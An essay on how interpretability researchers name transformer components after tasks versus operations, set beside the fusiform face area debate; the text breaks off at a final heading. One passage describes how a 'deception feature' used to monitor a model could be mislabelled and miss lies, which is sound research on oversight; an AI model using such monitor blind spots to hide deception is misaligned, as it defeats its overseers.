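# Does a Model Component Serve One Task or Perform a General Operation? How to Test the Name It Is Given

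## Components, tasks and two ways of naming

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers divide the network into components, parts they can measure and alter separately, and try to work out what each one does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

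Once researchers know that a component matters, they often name it after the task on which they found it. They call it a "verification head" if it matters when the model checks an answer, or an "answer selection head" if it matters when the model picks an answer from a list. But the component may be performing a more basic operation, such as detecting that two tokens match, which is needed for checking an answer and for many unrelated tasks. Neuroscientists have long had a similar argument about whether the fusiform face area, a patch of the human brain that responds strongly to faces, is specific to them.

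### Inside a transformer

The components discussed here are parts of transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so every token position carries a running total, called the residual stream. Layers pass information to later layers through this stream, which does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a component in layer 20 can use something that a component in layer 3 supplied. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the score, the more likely the token is to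 come next.

Attention heads move information between positions. Several heads work side by side in each layer, and each adds its own output to the stream independently of the others. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key vector $k_j$. How well the query matches each key determines the attention weights:

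$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then uses the weights to mix the vectors $x_j$ at those positions, and passes the mixture through two learned matrices:

$$h(x)_i = W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

The query-key part determines where the head reads, and the output-value part, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, which matters a good deal for naming because attention weights show only where a head reads. Two heads may both read from the last person mentioned, but one may make that person's name a more likely prediction and the other may make it less likely.

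Each layer also has a block of neurons, which work on one position at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has, and their outputs cannot each have a separate dimension. Partly for this reason, researchers often prefer to study learned features. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe features as meaningful, interpretable representations of anything from an edge in an image to the Golden Gate Bridge, and note that features do not correspond to single neurons when one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network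 that learns to reconstruct the first one's activations from a few active features at a time. Someone still has to label each feature, so the naming problem applies to features too.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the model again. If the score on a task falls, the component was helping. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded version. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 and fits those numbers to maximize the model's performance on a task, once with a slight pressure to keep heads and once with a slight pressure to drop them. Facilitating heads stay on in both cases, interfering heads go off in both, and irrelevant heads stay on or go off depending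 on the pressure. In Llama 3 models, about 63% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax problems, compared with 39% for mathematics.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another run instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on two matched prompts, for example "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the same sentence with Mary in Alice's place, then copies one head's activation from the Alice run into the Mary run. If the model now answers "Alice", that head carried the information about which name to give. The result depends on the pair of prompts, because patching can only reveal a component's part in whatever differs between them. Path patching refines the method by following a component's influence along one chosen route, such as from one head to another head's query.

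### Task-role names and mechanism names

A task-role name identifies the task a component contributes to. Two well-known examples come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the model GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about the store. "Name mover heads" mainly produce the answer. Four "S-inhibition heads" (S stands for subject), numbered 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 by layer and position, act on the name movers' queries and steer their attention away from John, the grammatical subject.

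A mechanism name identifies the operation that a component performs on its inputs. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that an induction head responds to a repeated token by attending to whatever followed it last time and copying that. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, the head promotes "Lovelace" after a second "Ada". *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) defines a copy suppression head as one that reduces the prediction of a token that has already appeared in the context. Neither name refers to a task, and both apply equally well whether the text is a recipe or a court judgment.

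He et al. borrow a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr that helps distinguish the two kinds of name. One can describe a cash register by what it computes (addition), by its procedure (add the rightmost digits, carry if the sum exceeds ten), or by the wheels or circuits that carry out the procedure. "Head 7.3" identifies a piece of the machinery. A mechanism name also identifies the step of the procedure that the piece performs, while a task-role name skips the procedure and links the piece directly to the task of the whole system.

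Component names often mix the two ways of naming. In "name mover", "mover" describes an operation and "name" describes the material in the test sentences. We won't know whether the heads move only names until someone tests them on other words. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which position to avoid and one about which token to avoid. In the regression that *MIB* (2025) reports from the original work, the position signal has a weight of 2.31 and the token signal 0.99. A signal that mostly means "not that position" could be useful in many sentences where the thing to avoid is not a subject.

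Mechanism names can be wrong too, particularly when they rest on attention weights alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a labelling scheme that sorts heads by thresholds on their attention statistics. Between 77% and 87% of heads kept their label from one draw of the data to the next. Yet the heads scored low on "induction" in an induction task, because the metric measured attention to the earlier copy of the current token, whereas an induction head attends to the token after that copy. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), a large group of heads was labelled "novelty" because they attended to the distinctive symbol in a sequence. The model kept most of its performance when the whole group was removed, and removing the "repetition" heads did more damage.

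### How a component comes to bear the name of a task

The reasoning behind many task-role names goes like this, for some task T:

1. Researchers write a set of prompts for T.
2. They ablate or patch each component on those prompts and rank the components by their effect on T.
3. They ablate the top-ranked components and confirm that performance on T drops.
4. They name the components after T.

Step 3 looks like a test of the name, but every measurement in the sequence uses T. A component that serves only T would cause the drop. So would a component that performs some general operation on which T happens to rely. Write $D$ for the observed damage to T:

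$$\frac{P(\text{dedicated} \mid D)}{P(\text{general} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{dedicated})}{P(D \mid \text{general})} \times \frac{P(\text{dedicated})}{P(\text{general})}$$

Both hypotheses predict $D$ about equally well, so the middle fraction is close to one and the experiment barely changes the odds. The researchers have established that the component contributes to T on these prompts, but this isn't evidence that T is what the component is for.

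Nam and colleagues describe the practice of finding heads and then ablating them to confirm their role. They acknowledge that their own method identifies which heads matter but not "why they matter or what they compute". In their example, a model sees ten pairs of opposites and must give the opposite of a new word. Some of the heads it needs may help to produce antonyms, while others may help to infer the task from the ten examples. Ranking heads by their effect on the antonym task does not separate these two groups, so all of them could end up being called "antonym heads".

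To separate them, the team fitted a mask over the heads so that the model failed when it had to learn a task from examples but kept its performance when the prompt gave an explicit instruction. They fitted the mask on five tasks and tried it on a sixth. Accuracy from examples fell to zero on the sixth task as well. Accuracy from instructions was usually preserved, but it fell from 98% to 21% on turning singulars into plurals. The transfer to a new task, which a study of a single task could not have shown, is what one would expect if some of these heads help to infer tasks in general.

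### Four possibilities

If a component matters for task T, there are at least four possible explanations of what it does, and they predict different behavior on inputs outside T.

| What the component is | Response outside T | Effect of ablation outside T |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated to T | Little or none | No harm |
| A general operation that T uses | Strong wherever an input calls for the operation, whatever the topic | Harm to every task that needs the operation |
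| Several unrelated operations | Strong on some inputs that have no operation in common with T | Harm to an assortment of tasks with no shared requirement |
| A function that changes with context | Variable, even between inputs that look alike | Harm in some settings, no effect or an improvement in others |

If the S-inhibition heads are dedicated to one task, they should respond when one person gives something to another and be inactive on computer code. If they perform a general operation, such as marking a repeated item so that later heads do not attend to it, they should also respond to a repeated variable name in code. They should then be inactive on any version of the original sentences that the model can complete without that operation. If they perform several unrelated operations, they might respond to both repeated names and closing brackets, and no single description would cover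 both. If their function depends on context, the same repeated name might lead them to suppress a prediction in one passage and support it in another.

All four are plausible. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding task-specific heads across a wide range of capabilities, which assumes that such heads exist. But the method does not closely analyze each head, and "task-specific" is relative to the tasks that the experimenters compared. A head can stand out on one of those tasks while performing an operation that is also needed for a task they did not compare.

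*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) provides direct evidence of general operations, at least in small models. The models learned two puzzles that each required a chain of look-ups. In one, a number gives how many places to count back; in the other, the model follows letters. Heads that were purely positional or purely symbolic mostly carried out a small set of recurring operations, and the puzzles broke down into those operations. Although the two puzzles have the same formal structure, the models solved the number puzzle by repeated counting and the letter puzzle by repeated matching. How similar two tasks look is therefore a poor guide to whether they share components.

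Mixtures may be the most common case. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) covers 1,024 heads and sorts their attention into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token or reading what followed the last occurrence of the current one. It leaves out attention to "sinks", tokens that absorb weight when a head has nothing in particular to read, since the weights have to sum to one. For the median head, the most frequent operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. This figure probably overstates how mixed the heads are, because the scheme classifies a head by where it reads relative to the current token and ignores what it writes. A head with one simple rule, such as "find the most recent verb", could read from two places back in one sentence and twelve back in the next, and would then count as a mixture.

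*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a head, L11.H4, whose effect changes with context. It lowers the correct answer's score on two rule-following tasks but raises it on an antonym task, where removing the head lowers the score. Removing it makes little difference on a country-and-capital task. Nam and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. When they repeated their fitting procedure ten times on the syntax problems, roughly 70% of heads counted as facilitating in at least one run, but fewer than 2% did so in every run. This result also has a milder reading. If a model has several sets of heads that can each do the job, a head will look essential in a run that selects its set and useless in a run that selects another, even though it computes the same thing in both.

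### Wishful names and relative functions

The worry about names is older than transformers. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", the practice of giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and is the person most likely to be misled. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could then be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

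Attention heads already have neutral names like G0034. "L11.H4" makes no claim about what the head does, and the problem arises when a more descriptive label replaces it. McDermott's programmers wrote their code and named it after what they hoped it would do, whereas interpretability researchers did not write the head's function and name it after the task they happened to be studying. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks, since a "reading comprehension" dataset tests a very limited version of reading comprehension and models can often do well on it through statistical shortcuts. A task-role name can combine the two errors. Someone calls a dataset "verification", someone else finds a head that matters on that dataset, and the head becomes a "verification head" although neither step showed that the model verifies anything.

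In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins argues that a part has a function only relative to an explanation of something the whole system can do. The heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste. It also makes noise, but we don't ordinarily call that its function, because explanations of circulation don't mention it. Cummins allows that the noise might help explain some psychological effect of heartbeats, and relative to that explanation the heart would function as a noise-maker. He makes the same point with a factory. If an assembly line makes several products, using a particular skill may be a worker's function with respect to one product but irrelevant to another.

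His definition has slots for a part, a system, the system's capacity, and the part's own capacity that helps to explain it. A task-role name fills in the system's capacity (T) and leaves the part's capacity blank. A mechanism name does the opposite. A complete statement needs both, such as "this head marks repeated items, and that helps to explain how the model finds the indirect object." The scheme also helps to make sense of L11.H4. A head might perform one fixed operation everywhere that helps on antonym tasks and interferes on rule tasks. Its role would then change while its mechanism stayed the same, and only a description of the mechanism could distinguish that case from a real change of operation.

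Cummins adds that such explanations are more interesting when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the system's, when they differ more from it in kind, and when more organization is needed to produce the system's capacity from them. "The model verifies answers because it has a verification head" meets these criteria poorly because it explains a capacity by positing a part that has the same capacity. "The model verifies answers by computing a second answer and matching it against the first" would, if true, explain the capacity.

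Millikan (2021) contrasts Cummins's notion of function with "proper function", which depends on an item's history, roughly on what earlier items of its kind did that led to their being copied. She thinks it is pointless to argue over which analysis is correct, and this report only needs to keep the two apart. Ablation and patching measure what a component contributes to a trained model as it stands. Whether training shaped the component for T is a historical question, which would take evidence from the training run to answer.

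### What a wrong name costs

A wrong name leads first to false predictions. Anyone who thinks a component is dedicated to task T, when it actually performs a general operation, will expect it to be inactive outside T and won't expect it to be active on code, lists or another language. Researchers also make the reverse error, when they give a head a general name on the basis of one task and then expect it to help on related tasks where it does nothing.

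A component's unexpected effects can cause harm when someone edits the model. Suppose an engineer studies L11.H4 only on the rule tasks, sees that it pushes down correct answers, names it an "error head" and removes it to improve the model. The model may well improve on the rule tasks, but it also gets worse at antonyms. The engineer has no reason to check antonyms, because the name doesn't suggest a connection.

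Monitoring is harder still, because the mistake may stay hidden. He and colleagues use deception as their worked example of a behaviour that researchers would like to trace to particular layers, units or attention heads. A "deception feature" would be appealing because someone could watch it while a model is in use. But if researchers found the feature by comparing honest statements with lies, it might actually register a conflict between a statement and something earlier in the text. Such a feature would pass every test built from those examples. In use, it would raise false alarms over detective novels and honest corrections, and miss a lie about something the text had never mentioned.

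## The dispute over the fusiform face area

The fusiform gyrus is a ridge on the underside of the brain. A small patch of it responds more strongly to faces than to houses, hands or household objects, and in 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun named that patch the fusiform face area, or FFA. The name specifies faces but not what the patch does with them. Isabel Gauthier, Michael Tarr and others have long argued that it is wrong to specify faces at all. In their view, the area performs an operation used in recognizing faces, and also applies it to birds or cars in people who have learned to tell them apart the way everyone tells faces apart.

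Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. A scan yields one number for each voxel, a block of tissue a few millimeters across that contains a very large number of neurons. If the area responds to cars, the face neurons may also respond to cars, or other neurons among them may do so. fMRI alone has trouble telling these possibilities apart.

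### Locating the area

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun first showed each participant faces and assorted common objects, and marked the voxels in that person's fusiform gyrus that responded more to the faces. They then measured how those same voxels responded in new comparisons. A researcher who picks voxels for their strong response to faces and then reports that same response has partly selected for noise, which a fresh measurement avoids. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, add that locating the area separately in each person accounts for differences in its position between brains.

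Each new comparison targeted a rival explanation of the response to faces.

| Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Intact two-tone faces against scrambled ones | The area responds to patches of light and dark |
| Front-view faces against houses | It responds to any set of similar pictures from one category |
| Three-quarter-view faces with the hair hidden against hands | It responds to any part of a human body |
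| Spotting immediate repeats among faces against doing so among hands | Faces attract more attention, or people inspect them more closely |

The FFA responded more to faces in every comparison. Later experiments controlled for the image itself by showing a face to one eye and something else to the other, which makes perception alternate between the two. The FFA responded more strongly while the person perceived the face, although the light reaching the eyes stayed the same. It also responded almost twice as strongly to upright two-tone faces as to the same images upside down, which makes the faces hard to make out. These results make it difficult to argue that the area detects a simple visual pattern, such as two dark spots side by side.

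But none of these controls varied experience. Adults have spent decades telling faces apart, and very few have done the same with hands. An area would respond more to faces whether it was dedicated to them or performed some operation that people mostly practice on faces.

### What the expertise account claims

Gauthier wrote *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account* (2017) in reply to a retrospective Kanwisher had published earlier that year. She traces the rival expertise account to behavioral work that predates the FFA's name. Turning a picture upside down makes faces much harder to recognize, but has less effect on airplanes or flowers. Many psychologists took this as a sign that people process faces holistically, taking in the whole arrangement at once instead of part by part. In 1986 Rhea Diamond and Susan Carey reported that experienced dog judges show the same effect for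 dogs. Kanwisher and Yovel object that nobody had published a replication, and that one careful attempt had failed completely.

Gauthier proposes that the FFA serves expertise in individuating objects that look alike because they share a configuration of parts. Individuating means telling one member of a category from another, such as recognizing a man as Adam. Faces fit because they all have two eyes above a nose above a mouth, and people practice telling them apart every day. If Gauthier is right, other kinds of expertise should not recruit the area, and expertise with letters or musical notation does engage other parts of the brain.

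Looser versions of the account have also circulated. A 2014 commentary, *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research*, describes the alternative to a face module as expert recognition of "any objects". A lack of response to letters would count against that version but not against Gauthier's. But her stricter version would be very hard to refute without an independent check, because its defenders could say after any failed experiment that the participants had the wrong kind of expertise. Her group has such a check, a behavioral test of whether trained participants process the objects holistically.

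According to the individuation hypothesis, a simpler relative of the expertise account, the FFA is used whenever someone has to distinguish similar members of a category, regardless of their experience with that category. Galit Yovel and Kanwisher tested this in 2004 with pairs of houses and pairs of faces. The houses differed in their windows and doors or in the spacing between them, and the faces differed in their eyes and mouths or in the spacing between them. The experimenters adjusted the pictures so that participants were equally accurate on both tasks, and told them in advance which kind of difference to look for. The FFA still responded about three times as strongly during the face task. This is strong evidence against the individuation hypothesis but only weak evidence against the expertise account, because the participants had no special training in telling houses apart.

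### Greebles

To test the expertise account directly, Gauthier and Tarr needed to turn novices into experts during an experiment. They used Greebles, computer-generated objects that each have a body and a few protruding parts in a standard arrangement. The shape of the body defines a Greeble's family, and individuals within a family differ only in their protruding parts.

For a 1999 study, Gauthier, Tarr and three colleagues trained five adults for about seven hours to recognize Greebles. Novices recognize a Greeble's family faster than its individual identity. Training ended when participants were equally fast at both, which the team took as the mark of expertise. The scans compared upright with upside-down Greebles and upright with upside-down faces, because the team reasoned that expertise applies only to the familiar orientation, while the shapes are the same in both. Before training,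 turning the pictures upright increased the response in the face areas much more for faces than for Greebles. By the end, that gap was one-seventh as large in the right middle fusiform gyrus. The scans used different Greebles from those in training, so the participants were not simply recalling particular pictures.

Kanwisher and Yovel raise several objections. The square region that the team analyzed was more than a centimeter on each side, so it may have included neighboring tissue that responds to bodies. The team also measured activation by adding up t-values, and a t-value has two parts:

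$$t = \frac{\text{mean difference between conditions}}{\text{standard error of that difference}}$$

The t-value for the difference between upright and inverted Greebles rises if the response to upright Greebles grows, but also if the measurements become less variable. The comparison also doesn't show how strongly the area responds to a Greeble after training compared with a face. The 1999 study partly addresses this second problem, because it found that the response to upright Greebles had risen against a baseline in which participants only looked at a cross, but it reported this result in t-values too.

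The most damaging objection was that Greebles look like faces. If they do, a face area would respond to them, and training might only teach people to notice the resemblance. In 2011 Brants and colleagues trained eight people and found a stronger response to upright than to inverted Greebles both before and after training. All eight said afterward that the Greebles had looked face-like. A 2013 review, *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, cites this work as suggesting that facial elements in the stimuli had activated the FFA all along.

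Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles*, suspected that Brants's team had used the wrong training. Gauthier had published two procedures. One trains people to classify Greebles by gender, family and individual, with ten individuals to learn. The other omits the family level, has twenty individuals, and mixes in Greebles that are never named. Brants's participants took about 1,000 milliseconds to respond, roughly double the time in Gauthier and Tarr's original experiment, which suggested a procedure closer to the second. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned sixteen people to the two procedures and used asymmetric Greebles to make them less face-like. After training, the FFA's response to Greebles had increased only in the group that learned all three levels. In that group the area also showed adaptation: its response changed when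 one kind of picture followed the other, as expected if the same neurons responded to both.

Each group had eight people, so the lack of a significant change in the other group is weak evidence that nothing changed there. Still, both groups saw the same objects, so the result makes face-likeness alone an unlikely explanation.

Liu and colleagues also checked the inversion measure that Gauthier's team and Brants's team had both relied on. In the earlier studies they tabulate, the FFA responded more to upright faces than to inverted ones in seven comparisons, showed no significant difference in nine, and responded more to inverted faces in two. The two sides had therefore argued for years over what inversion showed about Greebles, although its effect on the FFA was inconsistent for faces.

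### Birds and cars

The quicker way to address the objection that Greebles look like faces was to use other objects. Gauthier recounts that she approached Kanwisher, whose views most clearly opposed her own, and proposed that they agree on a method even if they never agreed on the interpretation. They chose birds and cars, which look unlike each other and unlike human faces. Because one category is natural and the other man-made, a result that held for both was unlikely to be a quirk of either.

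The experiment, published in 2000, included 11 car experts and 8 bird experts. In the scanner they saw faces, cars, birds and familiar objects, and looked for immediate repeats of a picture in some runs and of its location in others. The right FFA responded more to cars than to birds in the car experts and more to birds than to cars in the bird experts. Because both groups saw the same pictures, neither the shape of a bird nor the shininess of a car can explain that reversal. The response to the experts' own category also peaked in the same voxel as the response to faces.

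Faces still produced the strongest response. The team calculated that expertise accounted for 32% of the difference in response between faces and ordinary objects in the right FFA, and for 36% in a smaller, highly face-selective region at its center.

Kanwisher had helped design the study and asked for extra analyses, but chose not to be an author. According to Gauthier, she then planned a replication with a new postdoctoral researcher, Yaoda Xu. They worried that long blocks of a single category had let experts pay more attention whenever their favorite category came up. Xu therefore used an event-related design, which measures the response to individual trials. Her 2005 paper reported "a strong expertise effect in the right FFA". Kanwisher again declined to be an author. This account comes from one side of the dispute, though both papers acknowledge support from Kanwisher's grants.

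### Attention, effect size and failed replications

The argument then moved to what the bird and car results meant. Kanwisher's case stayed much the same from the 2006 review to the 2017 retrospective that Gauthier answers. She argues that experts may simply pay more attention to things they love, and that the effects are small, extend beyond the FFA, and do not appear in some studies.

Kanwisher and Yovel make a good argument that attention could explain the expertise effect. In the 2000 study, experts' behavioral skill correlated strongly with their brain response when they watched for repeated locations (0.75 for car experts and 0.82 for bird experts), but barely when they watched for repeated pictures (0.10 and 0.004), which requires telling the cars or birds apart. If the area were specialized for expert discrimination, the correlation should be strongest in the picture task. Attention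 would explain the pattern, because the picture task makes everyone look closely at the objects, while the location task lets the objects distract experts.

Gauthier's team had offered another explanation, that the picture task makes novices discriminate too, though feature by feature, whereas in the location task only experts discriminate automatically. Both explanations fit the results, and the correlations come from only 12 people divided into two groups, so it took further experiments to test the explanations against each other. In 2010 Harel and colleagues found that the effects of car expertise were spread over many areas and weakened when cars were irrelevant to the task. Rankin McGugin, Gauthier and colleagues then ran two studies that made it harder to attend to the cars. Expertise effects shrank in most visual areas but remained robust in the middle part of the FFA. Gauthier adds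 that gray matter thickness in the FFA predicts how well people recognize vehicles. Attention during a scan can't change that thickness, but thickness doesn't show what the tissue computes, so the experiments that manipulated attention are stronger evidence.

The two sides measured the size of the expertise effect differently. Kanwisher and Yovel compare responses within a brain, where faces still produce at least twice the response of any object of expertise. Gauthier compares people with different levels of skill. Across five published studies of car expertise, people's skill with cars and their FFA's selectivity for cars had an average correlation of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.65). Skill therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in selectivity between people (0.54 squared), a large effect by the usual standards in psychology. A follow-up study in 2014 found a maximum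 correlation of 0.54 in the right middle FFA, and 0.44 when the team restricted the analysis to face-selective voxels within 25 square millimeters at the center.

Both comparisons can be right. A region might respond twice as strongly to faces as to cars in everyone and still respond more to cars in people who know cars than in people who don't. The correlation shows that the area's response varies with non-face expertise, but not that it responds as strongly to cars as to faces. Gauthier notes that nobody knows how much experience with cars would equal an ordinary person's experience with faces.

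One of the studies that Kanwisher and Yovel cite found only a marginal trend toward an expertise effect in the FFA, and another found no effect. Gauthier replies that the study with no effect had tested people's knowledge of modern cars and then shown them antique ones in the scanner. Her group later found that modern-car experts process modern cars holistically but not antique ones. Three laboratory training studies found no increase in the FFA for novel objects that did not resemble faces or bodies, although all three found an increase in a neighboring region that responds to the shapes of objects in general. Gauthier objects that two of these studies had only six and nine participants and did not check whether the training had produced holistic processing. Her objections are reasonable, but the one about sample size also applies to her own Greeble study, which had five participants.

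The spread beyond the FFA is less of a problem for her than it seems. Knowing a lot about cars probably changes many visual processes, and faces also activate many regions besides the FFA. In 12 people whose FFAs were large enough to divide into concentric rings, McGugin's team found that the correlation with car expertise held over an area of 200 square millimeters and was no longer evident outside it. That boundary is about as sharp as the one for the response to faces.

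Scanner resolution complicates all of these comparisons. Several studies found that the FFA responds strongly to headless bodies. When Kanwisher's group scanned with voxels of 1.4 × 1.4 × 2 millimeters instead of the usual 3 × 3 × 4, the area separated into two adjacent regions, one selective for faces and the other for bodies. The apparent response to bodies had come from voxels that straddled both. High-resolution scans have also misled people. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* mentions a report that the FFA is selective for things besides faces and notes a later partial retraction in this line of work.

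### Brain damage and electrical stimulation

The results so far show what makes the FFA respond. To learn what it is needed for, researchers have to see what happens without it. Some people lose the ability to recognize faces after brain damage (prosopagnosia), though they still know who their friends are and can identify them by voice. The damage is typically very close to the FFA. Most of these patients also have trouble with objects, but that is weak evidence that faces and objects share a mechanism, because strokes and injuries usually destroy much more tissue than one small area.

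Patients who lose one ability and keep the other are more informative. Kanwisher and Yovel describe a few who can no longer recognize faces but have no detectable problem with objects. They also describe a patient, CK, who has severe difficulty recognizing objects but recognizes faces normally. Together these cases form a double dissociation, meaning that each ability can fail without the other, so face recognition cannot simply be the harder task that any damage would impair first. CK had also collected toy soldiers, and lost the ability to tell them apart. If the expertise account were right, we would expect this skill to survive along with face recognition, because toy soldiers are similar objects with a common arrangement of parts.

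In another case, a person with lifelong prosopagnosia and no apparent brain injury learned to recognize Greebles at the normal rate. Learning Greebles evidently doesn't require whatever that person lacks. A defender of the expertise account could reply that the person learned them in some other way, such as by memorizing single parts. A test of holistic processing would help check this.

Other patients have losses that the expertise account would predict. One bird watcher with prosopagnosia became unable to identify birds, and another patient could no longer tell makes of car apart. But large injuries could also cause such losses by damaging two separate mechanisms. On balance, the evidence from patients favors a mechanism for faces that is at least partly separate from the one for other expertise. That evidence comes from only a handful of people, though, and the evidence from CK concerns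 a single hobby, toy soldiers.

Electrical stimulation is more precise. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes directly on the brains of people with epilepsy, and two studies found that stimulating face-selective sites on the underside of the temporal lobe briefly left patients unable to identify faces. The sites therefore contribute to recognizing faces rather than merely being active during it. Both accounts predict this result. To distinguish between them, an experimenter would need to stimulate the area while a bird or car expert identifies birds or cars.

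### Recording from single cells

Much of what researchers know about individual face cells comes from macaque monkeys, whose temporal lobes contain several face patches. In 2006 Doris Tsao and colleagues located face patches in two monkeys with fMRI, then used electrodes to record from cells in them while the monkeys viewed 96 images. Of 320 cells that responded to the images, 97% were selective for faces, and most of those responded almost only to faces.

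Kanwisher and Yovel think this nearly settles the matter. If the human FFA is similar, its weak response to objects in an fMRI scan may be blur from neighboring tissue. They acknowledge that any claim of selectivity is limited because there are infinitely many things that are not faces, and an untested object (they suggest armadillos) might produce a stronger response. Peter Földiák and colleagues had reduced that worry in 2004 by testing each cell with over 1,000 natural images. For some cells, the 70 most effective images all contained faces, and no other image produced even a fifth of the maximum response.

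Gauthier draws a different conclusion from the same recordings. Expertise effects appear even in the most face-selective voxels of the human FFA. If nearly every neuron there is a face neuron, as in the monkey, then face neurons must be processing cars as well. An expert who processes cars and faces at the same time should therefore suffer interference between them. In a 2003 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people judged faces while also keeping track of cars. The more expert they were with cars, the more the cars disrupted their holistic processing of the faces, with a correlation of 0.38. Scalp recordings and later fMRI studies found similar competition. These results are good evidence that the two kinds of expertise share some limited resource, although that resource need not be the same cells.

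Tsao's figures also leave a gap that more pictures of the same kind would not fill. They show which images make a cell fire most, but a cell could prefer faces because it measures something specific to faces or because it measures a general property of shape that faces have in abundance. Kasper Vinken and colleagues argued for the general explanation in 2023, after comparing how cells in and around the monkey face patches respond to faces and to other objects. To follow that argument, it helps to write down what a cell computes. Describe every picture by a list of numbers $\mathbf{f}$, taken from a late layer of a neural network trained to classify objects in general. A cell's firing rate $r$ is then approximately

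$$r = \mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{f}$$

where $\mathbf{c}$, the cell's preferred axis, is the direction in this space along which its firing increases. Faces cluster in one region of the space. A cell whose axis points toward that region will respond most to faces, but it will respond to every other picture as well, according to how far the picture lies in that direction. On the general account, each cell has one axis for everything. An experimenter who estimates $\mathbf{c}$ from pictures of objects alone should get the same answer as one who estimates it from faces. On the face-specific account, the two axes should differ.

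### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), again with Tsao as senior researcher, measured both axes in the same cells. They showed three macaques up to 2,000 human faces and 1,392 objects, each for 150 milliseconds, and recorded from two face patches with probes that pick up many cells at once. In the main patch, 54.5% of 310 responsive cells passed their threshold for face selectivity. The 2006 figure was 97%, but the two studies measured selectivity differently.

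They described each picture with 60 numbers and first averaged each cell's response from 50 to 220 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The two axes were almost unrelated. Axes estimated from objects nearly all pointed toward the region where faces lie. Axes estimated from faces pointed in many directions, and a cell's face axis could not predict its responses to objects at all. This seemed to support the face-specific account.

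Shi and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond slices. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds, a cell's face axis was aligned with its object axis, as the general account predicts. After about 100 milliseconds, the face axis turned away from the object axis, and in the two main dimensions of the space it clearly reversed direction in 62% of the cells. The whole population made this change in less than 20 milliseconds, while the object axis stayed the same throughout.

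The reversal makes sense if the cells switch from detecting faces to telling them apart. At first they fire according to how face-like a picture is, which is useful for deciding whether a face is present. After that, the features all faces share no longer help, because recognizing someone depends on how faces differ. The late code in effect subtracts the shared features, and the cells begin to respond to finer ones, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin. Shi and colleagues tried to reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen from the cells' activity. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, and a decoder trained on late responses also failed on early ones. With enough cells, late activity was better than early activity for identifying individual faces.

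Several controls rule out simpler explanations. The switch did not depend on how strongly a cell fired. Pictures of headless animal bodies produced stronger responses than some faces did but caused no switch, while degraded faces caused one despite producing weak responses. The statistical method also did not create two axes where only one existed. When the team applied it to artificial units built to have a single axis, it found matching axes for faces and objects. A second face patch, further along the visual pathway, switched later than the first, so a signal from the second patch probably did not trigger the switch in the first.

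Shi and colleagues write that they have resolved the long debate over whether this part of the brain uses a general or a specific code. They make a strong case that face cells in monkeys looking at ordinary pictures use both in turn. Vinken's team had not looked at how the code changes over time. But the 2026 experiment did not include objects of expertise, so it is still unknown whether long practice with birds would make these cells switch for birds. The switch may also be less specific to face patches than the code it leads to. Many neurons outside the face patches also changed their axes for the pictures they preferred, though more weakly and less consistently, and the team suggests that such switching could be common in this part of the brain. Calling it a "face switch" because face patches show it most clearly could repeat the kind of mistake that Gauthier attributes to the people who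 named the fusiform face area.

### Describing a response and explaining it

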